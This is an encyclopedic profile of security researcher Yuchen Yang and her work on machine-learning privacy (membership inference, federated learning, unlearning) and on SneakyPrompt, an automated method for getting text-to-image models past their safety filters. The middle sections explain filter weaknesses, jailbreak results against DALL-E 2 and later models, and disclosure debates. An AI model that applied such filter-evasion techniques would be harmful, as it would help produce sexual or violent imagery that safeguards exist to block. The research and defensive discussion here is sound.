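# Yuchen Yang: career and research on machine-learning privacy and generative-model safety

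## Education, collaborators and career

Yuchen Yang is a computer security researcher who studies privacy in machine learning and the misuse of generative AI. In July 2025 she joined Pennsylvania State University as a tenure-track assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology. She earned her PhD in computer science at Johns Hopkins University under Yinzhi Cao and also worked closely with Neil Gong of Duke University during the doctorate, according to Penn State's staff directory. Many pages still list Johns Hopkins as her affiliation because most of her papers predate the move. Her best-known work is *SneakyPrompt*, a 2023 study that found weaknesses in the safety filters of image generators.

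Her early papers concern training data. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Models often respond slightly differently to records they were trained on, for instance with more confidence, and an outsider can use this difference to learn private information. For example, if every record in a training set came from patients with one disease, finding out that a person's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis.

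Federated learning trains one shared model across many data holders, called clients, who send model updates and keep their raw data. A group of hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way without pooling their patient files. Each hospital computes an update from its own records, a central server combines the updates, and the cycle repeats. However, the updates and the finished model can both still leak information about the underlying records. One of Yang's 2023 papers addresses this problem by proposing a defence of federated learning against membership inference.

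Most of her later papers are about generative models. A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that offer such models usually add a safety filter, which blocks prompts or images judged to be harmful. Some filters check the prompt before the model generates an image, and others check the image before the user sees it.

### Cao's group at Johns Hopkins

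Cao came to Johns Hopkins from Lehigh University in August 2018 and is now an associate professor there and technical director of its Information Security Institute. Cao studies the security and privacy of the web, smartphones and machine learning, mainly through program analysis, the systematic examination of software for flaws. Much of Cao's reputation comes from work on JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. That work found previously unknown flaws in more than 2,500 websites and in shared code packages, and over 80 of the flaws are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

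Yang's publications all belong to the group's machine-learning work rather than this web work. In 2025, Cao received the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's Test of Time Award for a 2015 paper on machine unlearning, the removal of particular records' influence from a trained model. Yang co-authored a preprint on the same problem in 2024.

She seems to have joined the group's research before she started her doctorate. Her first paper with Cao appeared as a preprint in January 2021. According to a December 2023 article, she was then in the third year of her PhD, which would mean she started it in autumn 2021.

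### Co-authors

Yang wrote five early papers with Cao, Gong, Bo Hui and Haolin Yuan, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. In computer security, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Cao is listed last on all five papers. Hui is first author of the earliest, on membership inference, with Yang second. Yuan is first author of the next, a 2022 paper on federated learning, with Yang third. Yang is first author of the team's three 2023 papers, including the preprint of *SneakyPrompt*. Philippe Burlina also co-wrote three of the five papers, and Neil Fendley co-wrote one.

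The research on training-data privacy was a team effort led by different people in turn, so not all of it can be credited to Yang. Her claim to credit is strongest for the 2023 papers.

Gong's contribution is harder to identify because author order gives little information about what middle authors did. Gong had co-written well-cited papers on attacking and defending federated learning before most of these appeared, so it is plausible that Gong influenced the choice of subject. Jinyuan Jia, who finished a PhD under Gong in 2022, is an assistant professor in the Penn State college where Yang now works, according to the Gong group's page at Duke University.

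Cao, one of Yang's co-authors on *SneakyPrompt*, also co-wrote her 2024 paper on video monitoring and her 2025 paper on image matching. Her other *SneakyPrompt* co-authors, Hui, Yuan and Gong, did not co-write either paper.

### Publications, 2021 to 2025

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, which select papers through peer review. The table lists eleven works. A preprint has its own entry only if no conference version is on record.

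| Year | Work | Venue | Yang's place among the authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* | NDSS | 2nd of 6 | Membership inference |
| 2022 | *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Distributional Transformation* | ECCV | 3rd of 6 | Federated learning among clients with dissimilar data |
| 2023 | *Fortifying Federated Learning against Membership Inference Attacks via Client-level Input Perturbation* | DSN | 1st of 7 | Defence against membership inference |
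| 2023 | *PrivateFL* | USENIX Security | 1st of 5 | Federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an output |
| 2024 (preprint May 2023) | *SneakyPrompt* | IEEE S&P | 1st of 5 | Safety filters of text-to-image models |
| 2024 | *SafeGen* | ACM CCS | 2nd of 7 | Preventing sexual images from text-to-image models |
| 2024 | *Follow the Rules* | ECCV | 1st of 5 | Spotting unusual events in video with language models |
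| 2024 | *RippleCOT* | Findings of EMNLP | Co-author | Changing individual facts in language models |
| 2024 | *Pseudo-Probability Unlearning* | Preprint | Co-author | Machine unlearning |
| 2025 | *CertPHash* | USENIX Security | 1st of 5 | Perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking images |
| 2025 (March) | *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* | Preprint | Co-author | Safeguards of text-to-image models |

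Yang has published at the four leading computer security conferences: NDSS, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS. ECCV is a computer vision conference, EMNLP covers language processing, and DSN covers dependable computer systems. She is first author of five of the eleven works.

Yang's first work on generative models was *SneakyPrompt*, released as a preprint in May 2023. Her last two federated-learning papers came out the same year, and four of the six works listed after them concern models that generate images or text. The subtitle of *SneakyPrompt* changed between the preprint and the conference version, from "evaluating robustness" of safety filters to "jailbreaking" the models, which means getting them to produce content their safeguards are meant to block.

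Some bibliographies of Yang's work omit *SafeGen*, the paper behind the mention of ACM CCS in her Penn State directory entry. ACM SIGSAC's *Accepted Papers*, the conference organisers' own list, has Xinfeng Li of Zhejiang University as first author and Yuchen Yang of Johns Hopkins as second. The other five authors are all from Zhejiang, and neither Cao nor Gong took part. It was therefore someone else's project, but in it Yang worked on defending against the problem that *SneakyPrompt* had exposed.

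Unlike a safety filter, *SafeGen* changes the text-to-image model itself, so that the model loses much of its ability to draw sexual content whatever the prompt. In tests reported in *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a competing defence, a model with *SafeGen* produced an image for every harmless prompt, while defences that screen prompts refused some of them. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, the rate at which *SafeGen* removed nudity ranged from about 59% to 92% across the test sets. These figures call for some caution because they come from a team promoting its own system, although the perfect score on harmless prompts does not favour that system.

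### Other researchers with the same name

Yuchen Yang is a common name, and automatic databases confuse the researchers who share it. She appears in dblp as "Yuchen Yang 0001". Yuchen Yang 0002 works at the Bioinformatics Institute in Singapore, and Yuchen Yang 0003 works at Fudan University in Shanghai. Another Yuchen Yang is an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to the researcher-profile site Loop.

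Another researcher named Yuchen Yang also has a Johns Hopkins doctorate and is easily mistaken for her. That researcher earned a PhD in biostatistics from the university's school of public health, then took a postdoctoral post with PennCIL, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, not Penn State.

The research page that her own university, Penn State, automatically compiles for her also seems to include other people's work. Of the five publications on it, only *CertPHash* and *Follow the Rules* are clearly hers. Two others are about image segmentation, the division of a picture into meaningful regions, and one of them is explicitly about medical images. The fifth predicts speakers' demographic traits from recordings of their speech. None of these three shares a co-author with her security papers, and all three look like the work of namesakes. A citation total taken from the page would therefore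 probably credit her with other people's citations. One of the segmentation papers has 21, compared with 31 for *Follow the Rules*.

### Recognition and service

According to Penn State's directory entry, MIT Technology Review and IEEE Spectrum have covered her research, which also appears in the "Normalized Top-100 Security Papers". *SneakyPrompt* ranks 45th on that list, with 67 Google Scholar citations as of January 2025.

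*SneakyPrompt*'s 67 citations are few for such a list. The paper in 46th place, a 2014 work on anonymous digital payments, has 2,678. The normalised list compares each paper's citations with the average for its year. Konrad Rieck, a computer security researcher, compiled the original ranking from papers at the field's top conferences and added the normalised version because older papers have had longer to collect citations, according to Boing Boing's *Ranking the most influential computer security papers ever published* (2018). *SneakyPrompt* was 1,742% above the 2024 average, which implies an average of between three and four citations.

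The ranking shows that other researchers took up *SneakyPrompt* unusually fast. But when the average is below four citations, a couple of dozen more or fewer can move a paper a long way up or down the list. *SneakyPrompt* also had a head start, because the list treats it as a 2024 paper although it had been public since May 2023, and Google Scholar normally combines citations to a preprint with those to the published version. A count from January 2025 can't show how lasting its influence will be.

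Penn State's directory lists Yang as having served on the program committees of IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, DSN and the machine-learning and vision conferences ICLR and ICCV, and as having worked for the journal TDSC. Program committees review submissions and decide which papers a conference accepts. ACM CCS's *Program Committee* for 2025 lists her in the track on machine learning and security, still under Johns Hopkins. Among her early collaborators, Hui was on the same track, Gong was one of its three chairs, and Cao chaired the track on web security.

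Yang has begun to supervise doctoral students at Penn State. One of them, Zhiqi Wang, was a first-year PhD student in 2025 and has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Wang arrived with a paper already accepted at CCS 2025, written with co-authors other than Yang, on whether membership inference can reliably measure privacy. Yang's first paper, four years earlier, was also about membership inference.

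## Protecting training data in machine learning

Yang's first paper on privacy measured how much a model reveals about its training data. Most of her later privacy papers are about reducing that leakage or recovering the accuracy lost by protecting the data.

### Measuring leakage with BlindMI

*Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (Hui, Yang et al., 2021) introduced BlindMI, a membership inference method that needs very little access to the model. Yang was one of three equal first authors. BlindMI works on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Given a photo of a bird, a classifier might return 90% for "robin", 6% for "wren" and small probabilities for every other species. The tester, who could be an attacker or an auditor, sees only these probabilities. In the "blind" setting, the tester does not know the model's design or the correct category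 of the records being tested.

Earlier attackers often trained a shadow model, an imitation of the target, and studied how it treated the records it was trained on. This works badly if the shadow model differs much from the target. BlindMI avoids the problem by using only known non-members, which are records outside the target's training set. These are easy to make because there are so many possible images that a newly altered one is almost certainly not in the set.

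Hui and colleagues tried four ways of making non-members: applying an edge-detecting filter to an image, adding random noise, generating random pixels, and taking images from an unrelated dataset. Filtering worked best and random pixels worst. Twenty non-members were enough; on a set of retina scans, using 10,000 improved the score by only about one point.

The tester submits both the non-members and the records under test to the model, keeps the three highest probabilities for each, and calculates the distance between the two sets:

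D = ‖ (1/n_t) Σ φ(y_i) − (1/n_n) Σ φ(y′_j) ‖

Here y_i is the model's output for a record under test, y′_j is its output for a non-member, and n_t and n_n are the sizes of the two sets. The function φ maps the outputs into a space where the difference between averages reflects the whole distribution of each set. The tester then moves one record from the test set to the non-member set and recalculates D, the distance between the sets. D increases if the record is a non-member, because it is now grouped with other non-members, and decreases if the record is a member, because both sets are now more mixed.

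A simplified example uses only the highest probability and ordinary averages. Suppose two known non-members score 0.50 and 0.60, and three records under test score 0.55, 0.90 and 0.95. The averages are 0.55 and 0.80, a difference of 0.25. Each row below starts from these two sets and moves one record.

| Record moved | Average of records left under test | Average of non-members | New distance | Verdict |
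|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.925 | 0.550 | 0.375 | Non-member |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 | Member |
| 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.683 | 0.042 | Member |

The 0.55 record stays with the non-members, and the tester repeats the process from the new distance of 0.375. Moving the 0.90 record would shrink the distance to 0.313, and moving the 0.95 record would shrink it to 0.250, so the process stops with these two records judged to be members.

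Hui and colleagues ran BlindMI on eight datasets and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of "member" predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true members that the tester finds). The table shows results for the blind setting.

| Dataset | Best earlier attack, F1 | BlindMI, F1 | BlindMI, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 40.6% | 64.2% | 50.0% |
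| EyePACS (retina scans) | 71.1% | 77.7% | 66.2% |
| CH-MNIST (cancer tissue) | 71.7% | 75.1% | 65.4% |
| Location (check-ins) | 78.4% | 86.2% | 75.9% |
| Purchase-50 (shopping) | 59.6% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 76.8% | 85.5% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 categories) | 92.8% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| Birds-200 (photos, 200 species) | 71.4% | 96.8% | 95.5% |

Half the records in each test were members, so a tester who called every record a member would score 66.7%. BlindMI did no better than that on the census model, although it beat the earlier attacks by more than 20 points. It identified members much more reliably on the bird model. Models with many categories tend to generalise less well from their training data, which makes members easier to identify.

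In practice, most records an attacker checks will probably be non-members. Hui and colleagues therefore also tested BlindMI on CIFAR-100 with 39 non-members for every member, this time giving it the correct categories. Its F1 was 57.5%, while earlier attacks scored below 30%. Calling every record a member would score about 5% here, so this result is stronger evidence than most scores in the table.

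They also tested BlindMI against four published defences. It generally beat the other attacks, and they report that it could still score over 60%. On an evenly split test set, that figure alone is not evidence of leakage. They thought differential privacy was probably the best defence. A company can also weaken BlindMI by returning only the predicted category, without probabilities. The tester must then use a cruder test, which counts a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly.

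### DisTrans: clients whose data differ

The group's next paper was about accuracy in federated learning. In the standard method, FedAvg, the server averages the models that clients send. The averaged model can be inaccurate when clients hold different kinds of data. For example, if one hospital sees mostly melanoma and another mostly eczema, their changes to the shared model can conflict.

Yuan, Hui and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Distributional Transformation*, proposed shifting each client's images so that the local models become more alike. In their system, DisTrans, each client learns an offset, an image-sized grid of numbers, alongside its model. For an image x and offset t, the model receives two versions of the image:

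(1 − α)x + αt  and  (1 + α)x − αt

The number α sets the strength of the shift, and 0.3 worked best. The two versions add up to 2x, so together they preserve the original image. In each round, a client alternates between improving its offset and improving its model, then sends both to the server. The server averages the models but combines the offsets only when the clients' data are fairly similar, because an offset is of little use to a client with very different data. Each client ends up with the shared model and its own offset, which it also applies to new images.

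Yuan and colleagues tested DisTrans on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, which they divided among ten clients. When every client had the same mix of categories, DisTrans reached 82.9% accuracy and FedAvg 80.9%. When the clients' data differed strongly, DisTrans reached 89.1% and FedAvg 70.2%. The best alternative in the second case was pFedHN, which tailors the model to each client and reached 86.9%, only 2.2 points below DisTrans. On CIFAR-100 with identical mixes, DisTrans led the best alternative by 0.1 points.

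DisTrans was more accurate than competing methods when there were many clients. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 72.9% with 50 clients to 64.5% with 500, but the best competing method reached only 50.7% with 500. The offsets and the extra model layer increased the data that clients send by at most about 1.2%.

Yuan and colleagues list no limitations, but in their tests accuracy fell when clients trained for longer between exchanges, because the offsets fitted the local data too closely. They also did not measure privacy. DisTrans may reveal more than FedAvg, since the server uses the share of each category in a client's data to combine the offsets. A hospital, for example, could end up disclosing what proportion of its patients have each disease.

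### Client-level input perturbation

*Fortifying Federated Learning against Membership Inference Attacks via Client-level Input Perturbation* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a privacy defence in which each client alters the data that go into the model. Some other defences instead alter a finished model's output probabilities. They offer little protection against the server in federated learning, because the server receives the models themselves and can compute the unaltered probabilities.

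When a company trains a model in one place, most attacks come after it releases the model. In federated learning, attackers can act throughout training, according to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), and both clients and the server can defend against them.

More recently, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *United We Defend* that defences each client applies separately are ineffective against powerful attacks that follow a model throughout training. Such an attacker can compare how the model treats a record in successive rounds, which gives more information than a single look. Bai and colleagues propose that clients coordinate their defences instead. Because their finding is about client-by-client defences in general, it is a reason to doubt that input perturbation would withstand these attacks, but it does not show how much protection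 Yang's version gives.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever method an attacker uses. Let A be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

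One record can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy.

With ε = 2 and δ = 0.001, an outcome that has a 1% chance without Alice's record can have at most a 7.49% chance with it (e² × 1% + 0.1%, where e² is about 7.39). If δ is ignored, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that Alice's record was in the training set can end up at most 88% sure. At ε = 8, that limit rises to 99.97%. These are worst cases, and a real attack may achieve much less.

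Federated learning can use differential privacy in three main ways:

- **Local:** each client adds noise during its own training, which protects it even from a malicious server.
- **Distributed:** each client adds noise after its own training and the server combines the models through a secure procedure. This protects against a server that is curious but follows the rules.
- **Central:** the server adds the noise, so clients have to trust it with their unprotected models.

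The noise added for differential privacy tends to reduce a model's accuracy, especially in federated learning. In *PrivateFL*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Differential privacy with ε = 2 reduced its accuracy by 1.2% when they trained it in one place and by 12.5% when they spread the training over 100 clients.

They argue that noise worsens the averaged model by making clients less alike. Under local differential privacy, each client limits the influence of any one record on its update and then adds random noise. Even clients with similar data end up with different models, so the averaged model performs worse, as it does when clients' data differ. Under central differential privacy, all clients receive the same noisy model, but clients with different data amplify the noise differently as they train.

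Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing how well the model fitted each client's data during training. As they lowered ε, which meant adding more noise, the fit differed more between clients.

### PrivateFL

PrivateFL tries to undo this divergence by giving each client a personal transformation of its data:

T(x) = αx + β

Here α rescales each colour channel of an image and β shifts each pixel. The transformation starts with α = 1 and β = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. In every round, the client adjusts the transformation together with the model. The client sends the server its model but keeps the transformation, whereas in DisTrans it also sends the offset. Under local differential privacy, the client also adds noise when training the transformation. The resulting shared model has the same formal privacy guarantee as FedAvg with the same noise.

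The transformation has to make clients more alike without destroying the information in their images. Yang and colleagues tested several formulas on handwritten digits, with 100 clients holding two digits each. The model was 81.1% accurate without a transformation and 89.2% accurate with αx + β. Squaring the pixel values first made the clients even more alike but cut accuracy to 13.7%, little better than guessing among ten digits. The researchers describe their search as far from exhaustive.

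They evaluated PrivateFL on seven datasets, six of images and one of shopping records. The table shows selected results at ε = 2. The baseline is standard federated training under the same form of differential privacy.

| Dataset | Form of differential privacy | Baseline accuracy | With PrivateFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with CLIP | Central | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with CLIP | Local | 76.1% | 86.7% |
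| CIFAR-100, with CLIP | Local | 34.5% | 71.1% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters), 3,400 clients | Distributed | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), one round per client | Local | 45.3% | 50.2% |

The paper's headline figure, the 93.3% in the first row, depends on two favourable conditions. Clients have to trust the server, and they use CLIP, an existing model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to extract features from their photos. CLIP accounts for much of the accuracy, since the baseline reaches 86.1% with it. The PrivateFL results with CLIP also include a normalisation step, but that step alone changed the baseline by less than one percentage point.

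PrivateFL probably helps with both noise and ordinary differences between clients. With CLIP and no noise, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.5% to 83.9%. The gain was larger with noise, at 36.6 points under local differential privacy.

In a test on handwritten digits with local differential privacy at ε = 8, PrivateFL added 9.3 points when each client had only two digits, but 1.7 points when all clients had the same mix. It is therefore likely to be most useful when clients' data differ, as they often do in practice. It helps less when each client joins for only one or two rounds, because the transformation has little time to adapt.

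Yang and colleagues evaluated PrivateFL's accuracy and the differences between clients, but relied on the mathematical guarantee for privacy. Their default setting was ε = 8, which gives a weak guarantee. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) derives minimum success rates for certain efficient membership inference attacks on clients that use local differential privacy. It doesn't test PrivateFL, but its results are a reason to look closely at the chosen ε before treating a client as safe.

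### Making a trained model forget

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular records from an already trained model, for instance when a person invokes the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. The surest approach is to retrain the model without those records, but this takes a lot of computation.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AdaProb*, proposed a cheaper method, which they originally called Pseudo-Probability Unlearning. It has three steps:

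1. For each record to be forgotten, replace the model's output probabilities with equal ones. With ten categories, each gets 10%.
2. Adjust these artificial probabilities towards the model's original outputs, while keeping the total probability for each category across the dataset fixed. Perfectly equal probabilities would be conspicuous and could themselves reveal which records the model had forgotten.
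3. Adjust the model's weights until it produces the new probabilities for the forgotten records and roughly its old ones for the rest.

To measure leakage, Zhao and colleagues trained an attacker to distinguish forgotten records from records the model had never seen. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Across four tests, the attacker scored 65% to 71% on the original models and 50% to 58% after unlearning with AdaProb. Full retraining gave 49% to 55%. SCRUB, a leading earlier method, ranged from 52% to 78%, but an extended version stayed between 52% and 59%. AdaProb's privacy advantage over the best alternative is therefore small.

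Its advantage in speed is clearer, as it took less than half as long as SCRUB. However, in a test on CIFAR-10, the model's error rate on new images rose from 16.7% to 18.1%. Its error rate on the forgotten images was 25.4%, close to the 26.7% of a retrained model. The goal is to match the retrained model, because an unusually high error rate on forgotten records would reveal which records had been forgotten.

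How much the model forgets depends heavily on a setting that controls how strongly the method protects the remaining records. In a small test, raising this setting from 1 to 3 cut the error rate on forgotten records from 80% to 23%. In the privacy tests, the attacker used only the size of the model's errors, and Zhao and colleagues did not try BlindMI. They acknowledge that the optimisation may fail to converge and that the method so far works only for classifiers trained on labelled data, which excludes large language models.

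## Testing the safety filters of image generators

After studying what can be learned about training data from a model, Yang examined in *SneakyPrompt* which images users can get a model to generate and whether safety filters block those images.

### Three kinds of safety filter

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) knew of no existing classification of safety filters for text-to-image models, so they created one in *SneakyPrompt*. It groups filters by whether they examine the prompt, the finished image, or both.

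A text filter checks the prompt before the model generates an image. The simplest kind searches the prompt for forbidden words. This can block an innocent request, such as one for a chicken breast on a plate, and allow a harmful one that uses only everyday words. Other text filters are designed to assess the prompt's meaning. Some convert the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and block it if it is too close to a forbidden phrase. Others use a classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable prompts. Text filters are cheap to run because the company does not pay to generate images that it then discards. But they do not check the image, so they cannot block explicit images generated from innocent prompts.

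An image filter is usually a classifier trained on pictures that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. It can catch an explicit picture however the user worded the request. But it detects only the kinds of harm in its training examples, so a classifier trained on nudity may pass a picture of a beheading.

The third kind uses both text and images. Stable Diffusion's original filter is an example. It uses CLIP, which can turn both pictures and phrases into embeddings, to compare each finished image with 17 forbidden concepts. The measure is cosine similarity:

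cos(v, cᵢ) = (v · cᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

Here v is the embedding of the image and cᵢ is the embedding of the i-th concept. The filter blocks the image if its similarity to any concept on the list is above a cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.2 and a picture of a bloody fight scores 0.1 on all 17 concepts, the picture passes.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's safety filter and found that it covered sexual content but ignored violence and gore. Its developers had obscured how it worked and documented it poorly, which made it hard for others to notice or fix this gap. Rando and colleagues argued that developers should make such filters open and document them properly.

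Later filters have similar blind spots. The benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) tests an early version of Stable Diffusion, 1.4, with one filter at a time and no attempt to evade it. The table shows how often the model still produced a risky image in selected categories and on average across all 14.

| Filter | Explicit sexual content | Weapons | Blood | Theft | Political figures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
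| Keyword list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 4% | 20% | 66% | 16% | 19% |
| Image classifier | 14% | 84% | 74% | 82% | 90% | 67% |
| Q16, another image classifier | 72% | 30% | 8% | 82% | 82% | 47% |

One of the two image classifiers stopped most sexual images but let through most pictures of blood, while Q16 did the reverse. Running both would probably catch more than either alone, although both did badly on theft and political figures.

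The keyword list looks best, but these figures count only the harmful images that a filter missed, so a filter that rejected every prompt would score 0%. A keyword list also works better when nobody is trying to avoid its words.

Yang and colleagues tested filters against prompts designed to get past them. Filters with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, were generally harder to bypass. Among filters of similar size, those that used both text and image information did better than those that used only one.

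### SneakyPrompt and its reception

Yang and colleagues used an automated testing system to obtain prohibited images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and from Stable Diffusion with several added filters. Newer models have since replaced both, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Yang as third author, found that safeguards on text-to-image models were still vulnerable to automated testing.

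The 2023 study automated the testing of safety filters. Earlier tests, including the one by Rando and colleagues, were largely manual and specific to Stable Diffusion. An automated test can cover many filters and measure how they compare. Automation also makes the same work easier for someone with bad intentions, so it matters how the study was handled.

An ethics board reviewed the study and found it exempt. In the United States, such boards mainly protect research participants, and an exemption generally means that a study poses too little risk to them to need a full review. It is not a judgement on whether the findings could help abusers.

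The researchers also reported their findings to both companies. According to the paper, OpenAI did not reply, while Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was interested in building stronger filters with them.

Much of the press coverage dates from November 2023, six months after the preprint. PetaPixel's *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* (2023) reprinted some of the study's examples and reported that they no longer worked on DALL-E. MIT Technology Review reported the same for DALL-E 2. OpenAI may have acted on the researchers' report without answering it, or a routine update may have stopped the prompts from working. Blocking known prompts is much easier than fixing the weakness that made them work.

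The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on the study, *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), lists the study as an incident in which harm had already happened. An AI system wrote the explanation for this classification, and the OECD warns readers on the site not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. The classification seems too strong, since the entry describes only images that researchers produced in a test.

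Yang, then a third-year doctoral student, discussed the work with The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, the university's student newspaper, for a December 2023 article by Annie Huang. The article lists DALL-E 3 as an example of the models studied, but the preprint reports tests on DALL-E 2. The article also reverses the order of the paper's two titles, since "Jailbreaking" was the later one.

### The argument over publishing

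Two of Yang's co-authors explained the work to the press. Cao told IEEE Spectrum that breaking things is part of making them stronger, an approach Cao's group had long taken with websites. Gong told MIT Technology Review that the existing guardrails were insufficient.

Gong's point is relevant to publication because a company can say that its model has a safety filter without revealing how well the filter works, and outsiders have little other information. Independent tests give users and regulators some evidence, and give other developers a way to check their own systems. The paper, on which Yang is first author, makes a similar argument. Yang and the co-authors treat some evasion of filters as inevitable and end by hoping that model makers will use the findings to improve their filters.

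The main worry about this approach is that it also helps abusers. Yang and colleagues released their code, so people who could not have designed the system could still run it. The OECD entry also describes the weakness itself as one that anyone could exploit, including malicious users.

The risk of publishing research on evading safety filters depends on the model. A person who runs an openly released model on their own computer already controls its filter, so the research helps them little. When a company hosts the model, as with DALL-E 2, users can't simply turn the filter off, and published code could do more harm. But the company can also update the filter for every user at once, so publication is easier to defend if companies respond quickly to warnings. OpenAI did not respond, which was a poor sign.

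Some later researchers have published their findings with more restrictions. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) reports that its researchers notified the platforms behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok before publication, suggested countermeasures, and put all unsafe examples behind a password. For *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), the researchers released material for replication and defensive work but withheld prompts that readers could reuse directly against commercial services. These precautions may slow other scientists a little, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for making casual misuse harder.

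Getting an answer from companies has remained difficult. The *Scene Text* researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Google on 24 August 2026 and had received no substantive response by 15 September. That was only three weeks, though, and they had used a content-reporting form and an in-product feedback channel.

### Proposed defences and later results

Yang and colleagues suggested four defences:

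- **Check each word separately.** A filter that judges only the prompt as a whole can overlook one suspicious part.
- **Reject words that are in no dictionary.** The researchers called this simple and naive, and warned that future attacks might use only real words.
- **Train the filter on adversarial prompts**, meaning prompts designed to evade it. This strengthens the filter against known examples, but attackers may find new ones.
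- **Remove harmful concepts from the model**, for instance by leaving such images out of the training data. A model that has never seen a subject should find it harder to draw, although users may still be able to describe it indirectly.

The first two would be easier to adopt, because a company can add them to a finished system. The fourth requires more work from the model's owner but does not depend on spotting every bad prompt. *SafeGen* takes a similar approach but alters an already trained model.

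Stability AI now combines several of these approaches. It says in *Stable Safety* that it removes unsafe images from the training data of Stable Diffusion versions that it develops alone. It also reports using its own text filters and image classifiers to detect prompts and outputs that break its rules. It is unclear whether its contact with Yang's team contributed to any of these measures.

A more recent defence, *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), intervenes while the model is generating the picture. Text-to-image models of this type start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. GuardPaint checks the partly formed picture near the end of this process, when its content is recognisable. If a checking model detects nudity or violence, a second model redraws the affected area in five different ways. GuardPaint then picks the best version that is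 safer, still matches the prompt and has no obvious visual flaws, so the user gets an acceptable picture instead of a refusal.

Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint against five published attacks, including SneakyPrompt. The figures below show how often SneakyPrompt succeeded.

| Model | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
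| FLUX.1-dev, a newer model | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |

GuardPaint worked well on the older model but did little on the newer one, FLUX.1-dev. Even that small gain is uncertain, because the figures without GuardPaint come from an existing benchmark, not the team's own runs. Dhoot and colleagues also overstate a result for another attack on another model, describing a drop from 5.25% to 3.92% as a reduction to "near zero".

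The problem on FLUX.1-dev seems to arise partly because the model overrides some of the repair as it finishes the picture, which can leave blurred areas. The redrawing model is also always a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whichever model made the original picture.

The checking model is another weak point. It identified 78% of test images with nudity and 89% of those with violence. It has no categories for other harms, such as racist stereotypes. If none of the five repairs is good enough, GuardPaint keeps the original picture, so a detected problem can still reach the user. Repairs also take time, typically seven to eight seconds per check on the older models and about 20 on FLUX.1-dev.

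The attacks in these tests were not designed to defeat GuardPaint. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the checking model worked might fool it, and that they have no proof to rule this out. Yang's later work, *CertPHash*, seeks that kind of proof for the narrower task of image matching.

Researchers have also bypassed the safety filters of commercial models. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, raised the chance that DALL-E 3 would produce a prohibited image from zero to over 50%. In October 2026, researchers got nude images from newer OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). The prompts from 2023 soon stopped working, but companies have yet to solve the broader problem.

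## Defences for image matching, video monitoring and edited language models

In a 2025 paper on recognising copies of known images, Yang and her co-authors tried to prove that no small change to an image would defeat the system. In two 2024 papers, she worked on steering language models through their prompts, in one to monitor video and in the other to keep related facts consistent.

### How services recognise known images

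Online services use perceptual hashes to find copies of known illegal images, especially images of child sexual abuse. A perceptual hash is a short code that is similar for similar-looking images. A service compares the hash of each new upload with a database of hashes of known images. If the distance between the new hash and one in the database is within a set limit, called the matching threshold, the service treats the upload as a copy. An ordinary file fingerprint would not work for this, because changing a single pixel changes it completely.

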